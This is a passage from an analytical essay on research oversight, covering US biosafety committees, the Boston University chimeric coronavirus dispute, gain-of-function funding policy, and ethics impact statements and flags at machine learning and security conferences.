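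The guidelines are a condition of NIH funding, not a law. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply them to all such research there, whoever pays for it. NIH's *rDNA Compliance Reminder* warns that the agency can suspend or end this funding, or require its own prior approval for every recombinant DNA project at the institution. A company with no NIH money does not have to follow the guidelines unless another rule or a local law requires it.

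In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, David Gillum, a biosafety officer for 28 years, counts five main federal systems of biosafety rules. Only two carry penalties and procedures for establishing criminal guilt. One covers pathogens in blood, and the other covers "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins the government lists as especially dangerous. An institution that breaks the rules of the other three does not always lose its funding.

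### What the minutes showed

Like an IRB, a biosafety committee depends on what applicants tell it. Gillum recalls a researcher who left part of a plague project off the registration forms. The committee discovered the omission only by questioning the researcher, and it is unclear from the account whether it was deliberate.

The best-known outside attempt to check the committees came from the Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin, Texas, that campaigned against biological weapons. The NIH guidelines entitle the public to a committee's minutes on request, so the group's director, Edward Hammond, asked for them and assessed 218 college and university committees by their responses. According to GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), he concluded that the committees were ill prepared to oversee research with military or terrorist uses, and that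 giving them this job would be "unsound, and potentially dangerous".

The committees and the NIH office investigating Hammond's complaints replied that many universities had misunderstood the guidelines, which were broadly written and open to several interpretations. The office had already written to every committee in May 2004 (Patterson, 2004, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*) after receiving queries about preparing minutes and giving the public access to them. Hammond's method could not distinguish a careless committee from a careful one that kept poor records. But in their reply, the committees and the office also admitted that many universities still did not know what the guidelines required after nearly 30 years.

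Hammond's requests for records also exposed a concealed infection at Texas A&M University. In February 2006 a worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne bacteria. The select agent rules required the university to report the case to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but it did not do so until the requests brought the case to light in 2007. The CDC suspended the university's select agent research, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty. In October 2007 Hammond told Congress, in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007), that laboratories handling biological weapons agents had expanded unsafely since 2002 and that secrecy made the danger worse.

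Committees now publish more, with some reluctance. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) cite an NIH notice of March 2025 as the reason they are public. Main Line Health's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that members agreed to identify themselves only by their initials, to balance openness and safety, and to edit the minutes they had already posted. They also record that the membership list is not on the public website, so readers cannot easily tell who said what. NIH's draft biosafety policy would require institutions to post a current list.

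The draft would also require institutions to post every incident report online, including reports of minor accidents that they would no longer have to send to NIH. This would give outsiders much of what Hammond had to ask for, but it might also discourage people from reporting. After a series of accidents in federal laboratories in 2014, including one that exposed 75 CDC staff to anthrax, expert panels recommended a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting mistakes without punishment, like the one pilots use. Haines and Gronvall (2023), in *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, found that nobody had created it. They judged that the government had ignored six of the panels' 33 recommendations and only partly carried out another 11.

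### Dual-use research and the Boston coronavirus

Containment cannot prevent every danger from biological research. In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice reported that adding a gene to mousepox had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. The virus stayed in the laboratory, but anyone could read how they had made it. Biologists call such work dual-use research, because the same results can serve medicine or help someone cause harm.

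The main American rules date from 2014 and 2017, as Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*. The 2014 policy applied to federally funded work with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins if it involved one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen more harmful. The list did not include the coronavirus that causes COVID-19. A 2017 framework added a review before the Department of Health and Human Services would fund research expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent.

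In October 2022, researchers led by Mohsan Saeed at Boston University posted a paper about a chimeric coronavirus, made by putting the spike protein of Omicron, then the dominant variant, on the original 2020 virus. They wanted to learn which part of Omicron made it milder. In mice bred to be highly susceptible, Omicron killed none, the chimera killed 80% and the original virus killed all. Newspapers reported that the university had made a new strain with an 80% death rate.

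The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had both approved the experiments, and the researchers worked in a high-containment (biosafety level 3) laboratory. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that had given the group grants, objected that it had learned of the work from the press. Emily Erbelding, one of its division directors, told the news site STAT that neither the grant applications nor the progress reports had described this experiment. She said the institute would have wanted to discuss it beforehand and decide whether the experiment needed the review set up in 2017.

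Boston University answered that it had no duty to tell the institute about the experiments because it had paid for them itself. It said the paper acknowledged the federal grants because they had helped develop the tools and methods. The university also denied that the work was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, saying that the chimera was less deadly than the original virus.

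This last argument depends on the choice of comparison. The chimera was weaker than the original strain, which had almost stopped circulating, but in these mice it was far deadlier than the Omicron strain it resembled on the outside. Critics worried about combining Omicron's ability to escape immunity with the older virus's severity. The researchers could not have been sure in advance that the chimera would be weaker than the original, so the
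result does not show that skipping a federal review was reasonable. But the headlines were badly misleading. The original virus killed all of these mice but only around 1% of infected people, so the 80% figure is a very poor guide to the danger to humans.

The university had the better case on funding, because the 2017 framework covered research that HHS funded, and Erbelding described what her institute would have liked more than what a rule required. But the university's claim that it paid for the experiment with its own money is weak when grants pay for the experiment's tools. The local committee's approval could not settle the dispute either, because its main task was to decide whether the laboratory could contain the virus, and the dispute was over whether anyone outside Boston should have had a say in whether to make it.

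### From lists to self-assessment

In May 2024 the government merged the earlier rules into a single policy that would take effect a year later. It covered many more pathogens and relied on PIs to identify their own risky work. Before applying for federal money, and again during the project, a PI had to compare the research with descriptions of dangerous agents and outcomes. If the research seemed to match, the PI told the funder, and a review committee at the institution checked the assessment. The committee and the PI then drew up a plan to reduce the risk. Work that might produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen also went to the funding department for review.

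On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a stricter policy was ready, and it gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026, more than a year after the order.

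The new policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it to resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Work that merely could lead to such an outcome counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and may still receive funding after review by a new independent federal board. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that officials have replaced a limited list of pathogens with a judgment about consequences.

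The principal investigator still makes that judgment first, but now has to sign it. An official at the institution certifies the application under penalty of law, and the federal board may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises no concern. If scientists unexpectedly produce a banned result, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such a result can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

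A PI who falsely answers "no" therefore has at most a one-in-four chance of an audit each year, and the auditors would still have to spot the problem. An honest PI who misjudges an experiment risks the same five-year ban as a dishonest one. That gives cautious scientists a reason to avoid whole areas of research. After the select agent rules arrived in 2002, many researchers did so, according to Gillum, destroying their samples and stopping the work instead of complying.

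Scientists disagree about where the policy draws the line. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such research, thinks the wording is so vague that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, the biosafety expert who reviewed the 2014 recommendations, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology argued that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat illness.

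The projects already on hold give these complaints some support. About half of the 40 projects that agencies paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. With deadlines counted from July 20, the federal board was due by October 18, 2026, and the funding agencies' guidance by November 17. Universities have until January 16, 2027, to set up review committees.

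The policy closes part of the gap that the Boston case exposed. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must now assess all its life sciences research, including research it pays for itself, and report dangerous or potentially dangerous work to its main federal funder every year. Laboratories with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and extending the ban to them would take an act of Congress.

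Screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA is another control, and it does not depend on scientists' judgment of their own work. Under NIH guidance of November 13, 2026, listed in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, federally funded researchers must buy these materials only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, starting in July 2027. Screening can catch a dangerous order that a researcher never declared, but not an experiment that uses material the lab already has.

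### Whether scientists notice the risk

Self-assessment works only if scientists think about misuse. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed researchers who manipulate DNA or RNA in living things at one prestigious American university. They invited 347 people in early 2022, received 183 responses, and discarded 56 because the respondent had rushed or failed an attention check. They asked most of the remaining 127 about one of three risks: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of materials, or the release of information that others could misuse. These respondents stated how often they considered that risk and how often a typical scientist in their field should.

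| Risk | Faculty who met their own standard | Other researchers who did | Share with formal training on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 | 70% |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 | 13% |
| Release of information | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 | 7% |

Only 17 of these 84 people thought about the risk as often as they believed a typical scientist should. Yet large majorities felt personally responsible for it, from 71% for accidents to 93% for the release of information. They also did not find the risks very burdensome to deal with, giving accidents and misuse average ratings between 2 and 3 on a five-point scale. But only seven believed that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of the risks, and most thought these pressures discouraged it.

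These groups are very small and come from one university. Most respondents also worked with fairly harmless organisms, so some may have been right to think about misuse rarely. Still, the answers suggest that neglect has more to do with habit and lack of training than with hostility to the rules. The timing of review also mattered. Respondents expected information risks to be a mild burden when designing a study (2.39) and a heavier one when writing it up (3.29), when they would have results to lose.

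The biosafety professionals who are supposed to help researchers are not always well informed. Gillum and colleagues surveyed 1,096 of them in March and April 2024, just before the US government announced its new policy. They received 541 full or partial responses and analysed the 520 from the United States. Of those who answered the question, 31% said their workplace did research covered by the 2014 dual-use policy, and 12% did not know. About 70% spent most of their time on biosafety, which concerns accidents, and only about 7% on biosecurity, which concerns theft and misuse.

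About half of the academic respondents said their institution checked for dual-use risk in experiments that the federal policy did not cover, compared with 28% of respondents in commercial organisations. Institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to do dual-use research and had more effective ways of reporting violations, such as anonymous hotlines. Institutions that do dangerous work have reason both to hire staff and to set up hotlines, so this doesn't show that hiring more staff improves reporting. Several respondents may have worked at the same institution, so the percentages are shares of professionals, not of institutions.

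Gillum and the social scientist Kathleen Vogel drew on this survey, workshops and a two-day meeting in March 2026 for a white paper, *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (Gillum and Vogel, 2026). They argue that vague and changing rules lead institutions to choose measures they can defend to an auditor over those that best reduce the risk. Researchers respond by withholding information or consulting biosafety staff late, which causes delays that they then blame on biosafety. Some biosafety staff at the meeting also described softening or delaying their warnings because they feared damaging their relationships or seeming obstructive.

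Gillum and Vogel also point out that committees focus on approvals and inspections, while much of the risk arises between them, as scientists scale up an experiment or new people join the laboratory. They want biosafety staff to help design projects and to have clear authority to stop them. Their evidence is mostly testimony from people in the profession, who would gain influence from these changes, and the white paper does not measure how often anyone withholds information. But their account fits Greene's finding that scientists expect precautions to be less burdensome at the design stage.

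Getting involved earlier would take staff time, which committees could free up by spending less time on safe experiments. Greene and colleagues suggest a short checklist for every project, like one that the Netherlands Biosecurity Office publishes, so that only the few worrying cases get further review. NIH's draft policy would similarly let one or a few members of a biosafety committee approve several classes of lower-risk work on the committee's behalf, which the current guidelines forbid.

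## Impact statements and ethics flags at machine learning conferences

Machine learning conferences review research when the authors have finished it and want to publish, whereas biosafety staff want to join a project while scientists are still designing it. Three of the most prestigious conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Their organisers can reach people no other committee reaches, such as a programmer who trains a model on public photographs and never deals with an IRB. Since 2020 they have tried impact statements, checklists and ethics flags. Outsiders can study the results because the papers, and many of the reviews, are public.

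### The NeurIPS statements of 2020

In early 2020 the NeurIPS organisers announced that every submission must discuss its broader impact, including possible consequences for society, good and bad. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compare this requirement with older kinds of review. Unlike an IRB, NeurIPS asked how anyone might later use the results, and it asked everyone who submitted, including theorists. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that it did not apply to them.

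The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but reviewers could flag ethical concerns. Ethics advisers examined the flagged papers that were technically strong, 13 out of more than 9,000 submissions. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic datasets.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, and the paper won one of the conference's best paper awards.

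Ashurst and colleagues judged that 185 statements, about 10% of the total, amounted to opting out. They read the 361 shortest statements by hand and found 74 ambiguous, including one whose authors admitted, without elaborating, that their method "brings risk". The share of opt-outs is between 7% and 11%, depending on how the ambiguous cases are counted, and it varied much more by subject.

| Subject area | Papers that opted out | Average length of statement (words) |
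|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

The organisers might have hoped for roughly this, since it is hard to say what harm a proof might do. Three-quarters of the theorists wrote something even though they didn't have to. Some may have been conscientious, and others may have feared that a blank section would annoy a reviewer. Computer vision is less reassuring. The field includes face recognition, but its statements averaged only 166 words, compared with 223 for language papers, even without the GPT-3 paper.

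Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. Statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative". Only 37% contained any synonym for "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that counting words is crude. An author who mentions a use in hospitals, for example, probably means it as a benefit but may use none of the listed words.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300 statements. Bias came up in 24% of them, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment and the difficulty of interpreting models in 10% each, and effects on jobs and workers in 6%. Some authors left out negative effects or declared that there were none. The most common topics were ones that machine learning researchers already studied, so their frequency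 probably reflects how familiar the risks were in 2020 more than how serious they were.

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked researchers how they had approached writing broader impact statements. Of the 50 who responded, 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Of these 37, 31 wrote the statement without help from outside their team. The great majority spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one. More than three-quarters believed the statements played no part in the decision on their paper, and nearly 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. Even so, 16 of the 37 were confident theirs was adequate.

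Some respondents valued the exercise because it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". Others saw it as bureaucracy, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." No IRB assessed the survey. It reached people through Slack channels, mailing lists and social media, so it may over-represent people with strong opinions. But two hours is very little time for a task that experts on technology and society find difficult, and people who cared enough to answer the survey probably spent more time on their statements than most.

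### From statements to a checklist

The organisers of the 2021 conference dropped the compulsory section after gathering feedback from authors, who wanted more guidance and more freedom. They replaced it with a checklist on good research practice, which included a question about whether the authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors could put this discussion wherever they liked. It now counted towards the page limit, but the organisers allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements. Leaving it out was not grounds for rejection.

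Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2,334 papers accepted in 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 (33%). About 90% of authors had written one the year before. The search may have missed statements that used other words. The researchers checked 12 of the papers without a match and found no missed discussions, but with so small a sample, as many as about 22% of the unmatched papers could still contain one. The true share would then be around 48%, still a steep fall. Many authors apparently wrote a statement in 2020 only because they had to.

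Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the 2021 statements closely and found that authors often described harm as outside their control. They attributed it to malicious users in 33 statements (14%) and to use of the method for the wrong task or in the wrong conditions in 41 (18%). Another 18 (8%) dismissed the question because the work was theoretical. One paper on clustering, which sorts data into groups, said that such methods could raise fairness and privacy problems but that its own method should add no new ones.

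Only 26 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce the harm, and only five described one that the authors had put into practice. One of these five teams worried about the energy needed to train large models and pointed to its own algorithm, which required less computation. A faster algorithm is worth publishing anyway, so the team may have developed it without considering the environment.

The other change in 2021 was a stronger ethics review. Ethics reviewers commented on each flagged paper, and the authors could reply. The area chair, a senior reviewer responsible for a group of papers, then weighed all the reviews. Liu and colleagues read the 96 ethics reviews available for 50 papers. They could not see the ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers, which may have had worse problems.

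Ethics reviewers recommended adding something to the paper, such as documentation or a discussion of misuse, in two-thirds of the 96 reviews. They recommended removing something in only six. One reviewer who noticed that a paper had no impact statement told the authors they could add one to the conclusion "without substantive changes to the rest of the paper".

In one exception, a reviewer suggested that a team delete or replace its experiments on predicting whether a face is attractive. In another, a reviewer objected to 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of photographs that its creators had withdrawn. The researchers using it agreed to switch to a different dataset and explained that they had chosen it only because an earlier paper had used it. The reviewer changed this experiment by pointing out something the researchers had apparently not considered, and the correction was easy because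 other datasets could serve the same purpose.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and were always willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. But Liu and colleagues point out that NeurIPS verified the promised changes only when acceptance was conditional on them, which was rare.

### What the conferences ask for in 2026

The NeurIPS handbook for 2026 still requires the checklist and lets authors discuss negative effects wherever they like. It tells reviewers that a "no" answer is usually not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about limitations. The conference's code of ethics is firmer. It requires authors to pay participants at least the local minimum wage and to follow their institution's procedures for research on people, though an informal check by colleagues is enough if the institution has none. The conference does not accept research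 whose main purpose is to make weapons more lethal.

NeurIPS (2026) asked its volunteer ethics reviewers to review up to five papers each, with two weeks in July for the main round. They advise the people who decide on papers but cannot reject papers themselves. In extreme cases, the programme chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds. When they have done so, they have given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Authors can read and answer the ethics reviewers' comments, and the conference does not publicly label papers as flagged. By the standards of procedural justice, authors are treated considerately, and better than many IRB applicants.

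ICML kept the impact statement and does not count it toward the page limit. The conference exempts only position papers, which argue for a point of view and should explain their impact anyway. For authors with nothing particular to report, ICML's *Submission and Formatting Instructions* (2025) supplied a sentence saying that the work may have many consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This spares theorists from inventing far-fetched dangers. But readers cannot tell whether an author who uses the sentence thought hard and found nothing or did not think about impact at all.

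ICML's reviewers can flag a paper under six headings: discrimination, harmful applications, research practice, privacy and security, legal compliance, and research integrity. Flags for plagiarism and other integrity problems go straight to the programme chairs. ICML's *Research Ethics* asks authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly connected to their work, but doesn't require them to cover speculative uses of general-purpose methods. Authors who train models on copyrighted material must discuss this in the impact statement, so the stock sentence should not be enough. Authors who study people must show that they followed their institution's IRB procedures or qualified for an exemption. As the Linux case showed, an IRB may grant an exemption without considering the main ethical problem.

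At ICLR the ethics statement is optional, and reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. ICLR also publishes every submission and its reviews, including those of rejected papers, whereas NeurIPS and ICML keep rejected papers private unless their authors choose to release them. Researchers can therefore use ICLR's public records to study what authors do after a reviewer raises an ethical concern and the conference rejects their paper.

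### Flagged papers after rejection

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed ethics-flagged papers to their next public version. Among 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026. Of the 2,498 flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

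Authors often change a paper's title, summary and some of its co-authors before resubmitting it. The team therefore searched a database of academic publications for similar titles, names and terms, and found 601 likely matches. They read each pair of papers and confirmed that 446 of the matches were later versions of the same project.

For each project, the team found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They recorded a change of procedure if the authors had altered matters such as consent, oversight, or access to the data or model. A change of method meant different data, models, evaluations or experimental design. If the authors had only reworded their claims or added to the discussion of harms and limitations, the team called the change "mainly rhetorical". For example, if a reviewer objected that a dataset contained people's names, deleting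 the names would count as a change of method, while adding a paragraph about privacy would count as mainly rhetorical.

| What changed in relation to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 370 of the 446 projects (83%), the authors did not change the criticised methods and procedures. In the other 76 (17%), they took steps such as removing identifying details, adding safety tests, restricting access to data, or introducing consent or IRB review.

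To learn why so little changed, the team read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length during the rebuttal, when reviewers could still raise their scores, but some of the concessions they made were missing from the later version. After a rejection, the original reviewers have no further say over the paper, and the next conference's reviewers may not notice the same problem. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, because finding them could reveal who the authors are.

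The histories also suggest that ethical concerns seldom decided whether a paper was accepted. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the others discussed technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who raised it gave the paper a higher score than the others did. An author who wants the next version to be accepted has good reason to work on the technical complaints first.

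The team invited 25 authors to half-hour interviews, and three accepted. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers" and had revised mainly by adding tables and metrics. Another compared review to a coin flip and had rewritten the introduction and summary but left the methods and results almost unchanged. The third thought several criticisms were fair but saw the main one as a matter of presentation. That author's group nonetheless went beyond editing and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of labelling. Three volunteers cannot represent the field, but their accounts are consistent with what the team found in the papers.

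The 83% figure probably overstates how stubborn authors were. The coders checked whether authors had acted on a concern, not whether the concern was justified. When only one of four reviewers raises a problem, the other three may have missed it, or there may be no problem. An author who rightly ignored a mistaken flag is still counted among the 217.

Many of the 153 authors who changed only the wording may have done what the reviewer wanted. Nishi and colleagues do not report how many flags were requests to change the research and how many were requests for a fuller discussion. If ICLR's reviewers resembled the NeurIPS ethics reviewers of 2021, most of them asked for more text, and the conference has little reason to complain that authors treat ethics as a matter of wording.

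The sample also leaves out some cases where flags might have had the most effect. Of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers, the team traced 446, or 24%. Some researchers may have abandoned projects among the other 1,411 because of the flag, which would be the largest change a flag could cause. If they abandoned 100, adding those projects to the sample would raise the share with a real change from 17% to 32%. Another 641 flagged papers were neither rejected nor withdrawn, and their authors may have made changes before publication, while reviewers still had some influence.

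Other weaknesses could make the 17% too high. Some of the 76 teams might have added a safety test anyway, since projects develop between deadlines. In six of the 25 histories, the practice apparently existed before the flag, so a new sentence about consent may only describe what the researchers were already doing. The study has no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how often authors make such changes without prompting. The coders met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed.

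Even with these reservations, the finding about concessions is hard to dismiss. Authors can use the rebuttal to dispute a criticism they think is mistaken, so those who accept it in front of the reviewers and drop it afterwards were probably trying to win a higher score.

The team's main proposal is to require authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags and how they responded. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the concern without revealing the earlier verdict to the people judging the paper. This would make it harder for authors to abandon concessions they had made, but it would also oblige them to keep answering mistaken flags. Because the system would rely on self-reporting, some authors would leave flags out.

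### Security and internet measurement

Researchers who study networks and computer security often experiment on systems that other people are using, so some of their conferences have checked ethics for longer than machine learning conferences have. Prunkl and colleagues describe four run by the Association for Computing Machinery: HotNets, SIGCOMM, SIGMETRICS and the Internet Measurement Conference. These conferences require IRB approval before research on users or their data, and the programme committee may also judge for itself whether the work was ethical.

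Requiring approval beforehand partly solves the timing problem. A researcher who hopes to publish at SIGCOMM knows before starting that an IRB will have to see the plan, so the conference can influence the experiment months before anyone submits a paper. The conference's own review still comes at the end, and Prunkl and colleagues report that rejections on ethical grounds are rare.

In 2015, SIGCOMM considered a study of internet censorship that had made the browsers of thousands of people around the world test whether certain websites were accessible, without their knowledge or consent. Someone in a country that punishes people for visiting banned sites could have got into trouble for a request they never made. But the study produced information about censorship that would be hard to get in such places by asking for volunteers. After long debate, the committee compromised by publishing the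 paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy, much as PNAS attached an expression of concern to the Facebook study. Prunkl and colleagues conclude that review by a research community works less well when its members have not yet agreed on what is acceptable.

Security conferences have since added stricter procedures. USENIX Security requires an ethics section in every paper. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the Linux patches paper before its authors withdrew it, has a research ethics committee for submissions that worry reviewers.

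These committees have an easier question to answer than the readers of a NeurIPS impact statement. They mostly consider harm done during the research, and much of that is a matter of fact, such as whether the researchers warned a company about the flaw in its software before publishing. Reviewers can therefore check an ethics section about the conduct of a study. A paragraph predicting social effects is mostly open to disagreement. For example, whether a new way of generating images will lead to more fraud depends on what thousands of other people do with it.

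### Reflection or ritual

Prunkl and colleagues describe what impact statements might achieve. Technical researchers know where their methods fail, so they may foresee problems years before a regulator does. Writing about those problems could make reflection a habit and eventually lead researchers to choose different projects. The statements might also show outsiders which risks the field agrees on, and put computer scientists in touch with social scientists.

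A little evidence supports each of these hopes. Some authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey found it valuable to think about the impact of their work, and 16% had sought help from outside their team. The GPT-3 paper shows that a group with enough time and staff can produce a serious analysis. NeurIPS required the statement for only one year, with few examples and little guidance, so the results are a poor measure of what a mature system could do.

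The opposite view is that impact statements trivialise the subject. Prunkl and colleagues observe that the conferences ask computer scientists for a paragraph on the future of society, though nobody would ask an ethicist for one on whether an idea is computationally feasible. Authors may also have reasons to keep quiet about possible harms. Of the papers accepted in 2020, 39% had at least one author from industry, and a company is unlikely to welcome a frank account of how its future products could hurt people.

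Better guidance could improve the statements, but it could also make them more uniform. In the survey, 92% of respondents said that examples would have helped them most. One respondent predicted that authors would soon look to previous years' papers for "inspiration" and that the statements would become a formality. ICML now goes further by giving authors a ready-made sentence to copy.

Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that writing an impact statement can make authors feel less responsible. An author who explains every year that any harm will come from criminals, careless users or the field as a whole gets regular practice in blaming someone else. These explanations resemble the excuses that DuBois and colleagues found among investigators who broke research rules, although nobody has tested whether impact statements encourage such excuses.

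The evidence suggests that the process is a ritual for most authors and prompts reflection in a minority. Neither side has shown whether people who wrote a statement or received a flag planned their next project differently. That evidence would matter most, because anything researchers learned from the process would affect their later work rather than the paper under review. Australian health researchers changed their plans because they expected trouble from ethics committees, and machine learning researchers might do the same if they expected trouble from a conference. NeurIPS could investigate this, since it already runs IRB-approved randomised experiments on its own review process each year.

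### What reviewers can still change

Reviewers see a paper only after the authors have run most of the experiments. Replacing a dataset at this stage may mean repeating months of computing, and getting consent from people whose photographs are already in the training data may be impossible. Liu and colleagues suggest that authors who think about social effects at the start of a project can still change the research question, but most have little reason to do so before they write the paper.

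Late review can still affect what authors release. They can withhold a model, restrict access to data, warn a company about a security flaw or remove personal details. These steps may matter more than anything in the experiment, because much of the harm from a dangerous tool begins when others get hold of it. But authors may have posted the paper, code and data online before submitting. NeurIPS allows them to post the paper, with good reason, because researchers want to share results quickly and establish who was first.

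NeurIPS's only real sanction is to refuse publication, which it rarely does. Nishi and colleagues note that in 2021 it rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others conditionally. Conditional acceptance is probably the organisers' most effective tool, because authors badly want to be published and someone checks that they have made the required changes. Once ICML accepts a paper, by contrast, its authors may make the changes reviewers suggest but are not required to. ICML does publish the original submission and the reviews beside the final version, so readers can see which advice the authors ignored.

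Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require a short ethics submission early in a project, as a condition of submitting the full paper later. Reviewers could then question the data collection and experimental design while both could still be changed. But many machine learning projects have no clear beginning. A student might try an idea one weekend and, if it works, write the paper within weeks. Authors often do not know which conference they will choose, and those who missed the early deadline could claim that they started the project after it.

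Asking early is also not enough if researchers do not know how to answer. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British funding agency that asked nanoscience researchers to list their projects' risks in grant applications. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who considered larger effects had included specialists from other disciplines in their projects.

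## Making review compulsory: Stanford research grants and surgical checklists

The British nanoscientists had to think of their projects' risks by themselves. Stanford University also asks applicants for some AI grants about their projects' risks, but it provides a panel to discuss their answers with and releases the money only after they have done so. Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Researchers measured the effects of the Stanford rule by asking applicants and those of the Ontario rule by counting deaths and complications.

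### From statement to funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020. In Stanford University's *Q&A*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein traces it to an email about a rejected grant application, in which the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that institutional review boards (IRBs) consider risks to human subjects but not to human society. Most AI projects at Stanford never go before the IRB, but the researchers who lead them need funding. Bernstein and the political scientist Margaret Levi therefore asked the leaders of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds AI research at the university, to make the review a condition of its grants, and HAI agreed.

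In the process described in *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), applicants attach a statement, usually about a page long, on the main risks to society, groups within it and the rest of the world. For each risk, they give a principle that researchers in their field should follow and explain how their own design applies it. Early applicants tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers added the requirement for specific countermeasures.

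HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only the ones it wants to fund. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores, then decides which to pass and which applicants must reply. Applicants see the comments but not the scores or the reviewers' names. One of the chairs handles further correspondence, so panel members avoid open conflict with colleagues. The replies, including any new commitments, become part of the statement. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, this exchange takes one to two weeks. The panel then sends its recommendation to HAI, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

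One team planned to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers and which pupils the data would represent. It also asked whether software rewarded for keeping pupils engaged would learn to neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design for a classroom with a teacher present, to test the system on diverse groups and to consult experts on educational equity. These promises were fairly easy to keep because nobody had built the tutors yet. A conference reviewer would have seen the paper after the research was done, when the same changes would have required the team to start again.

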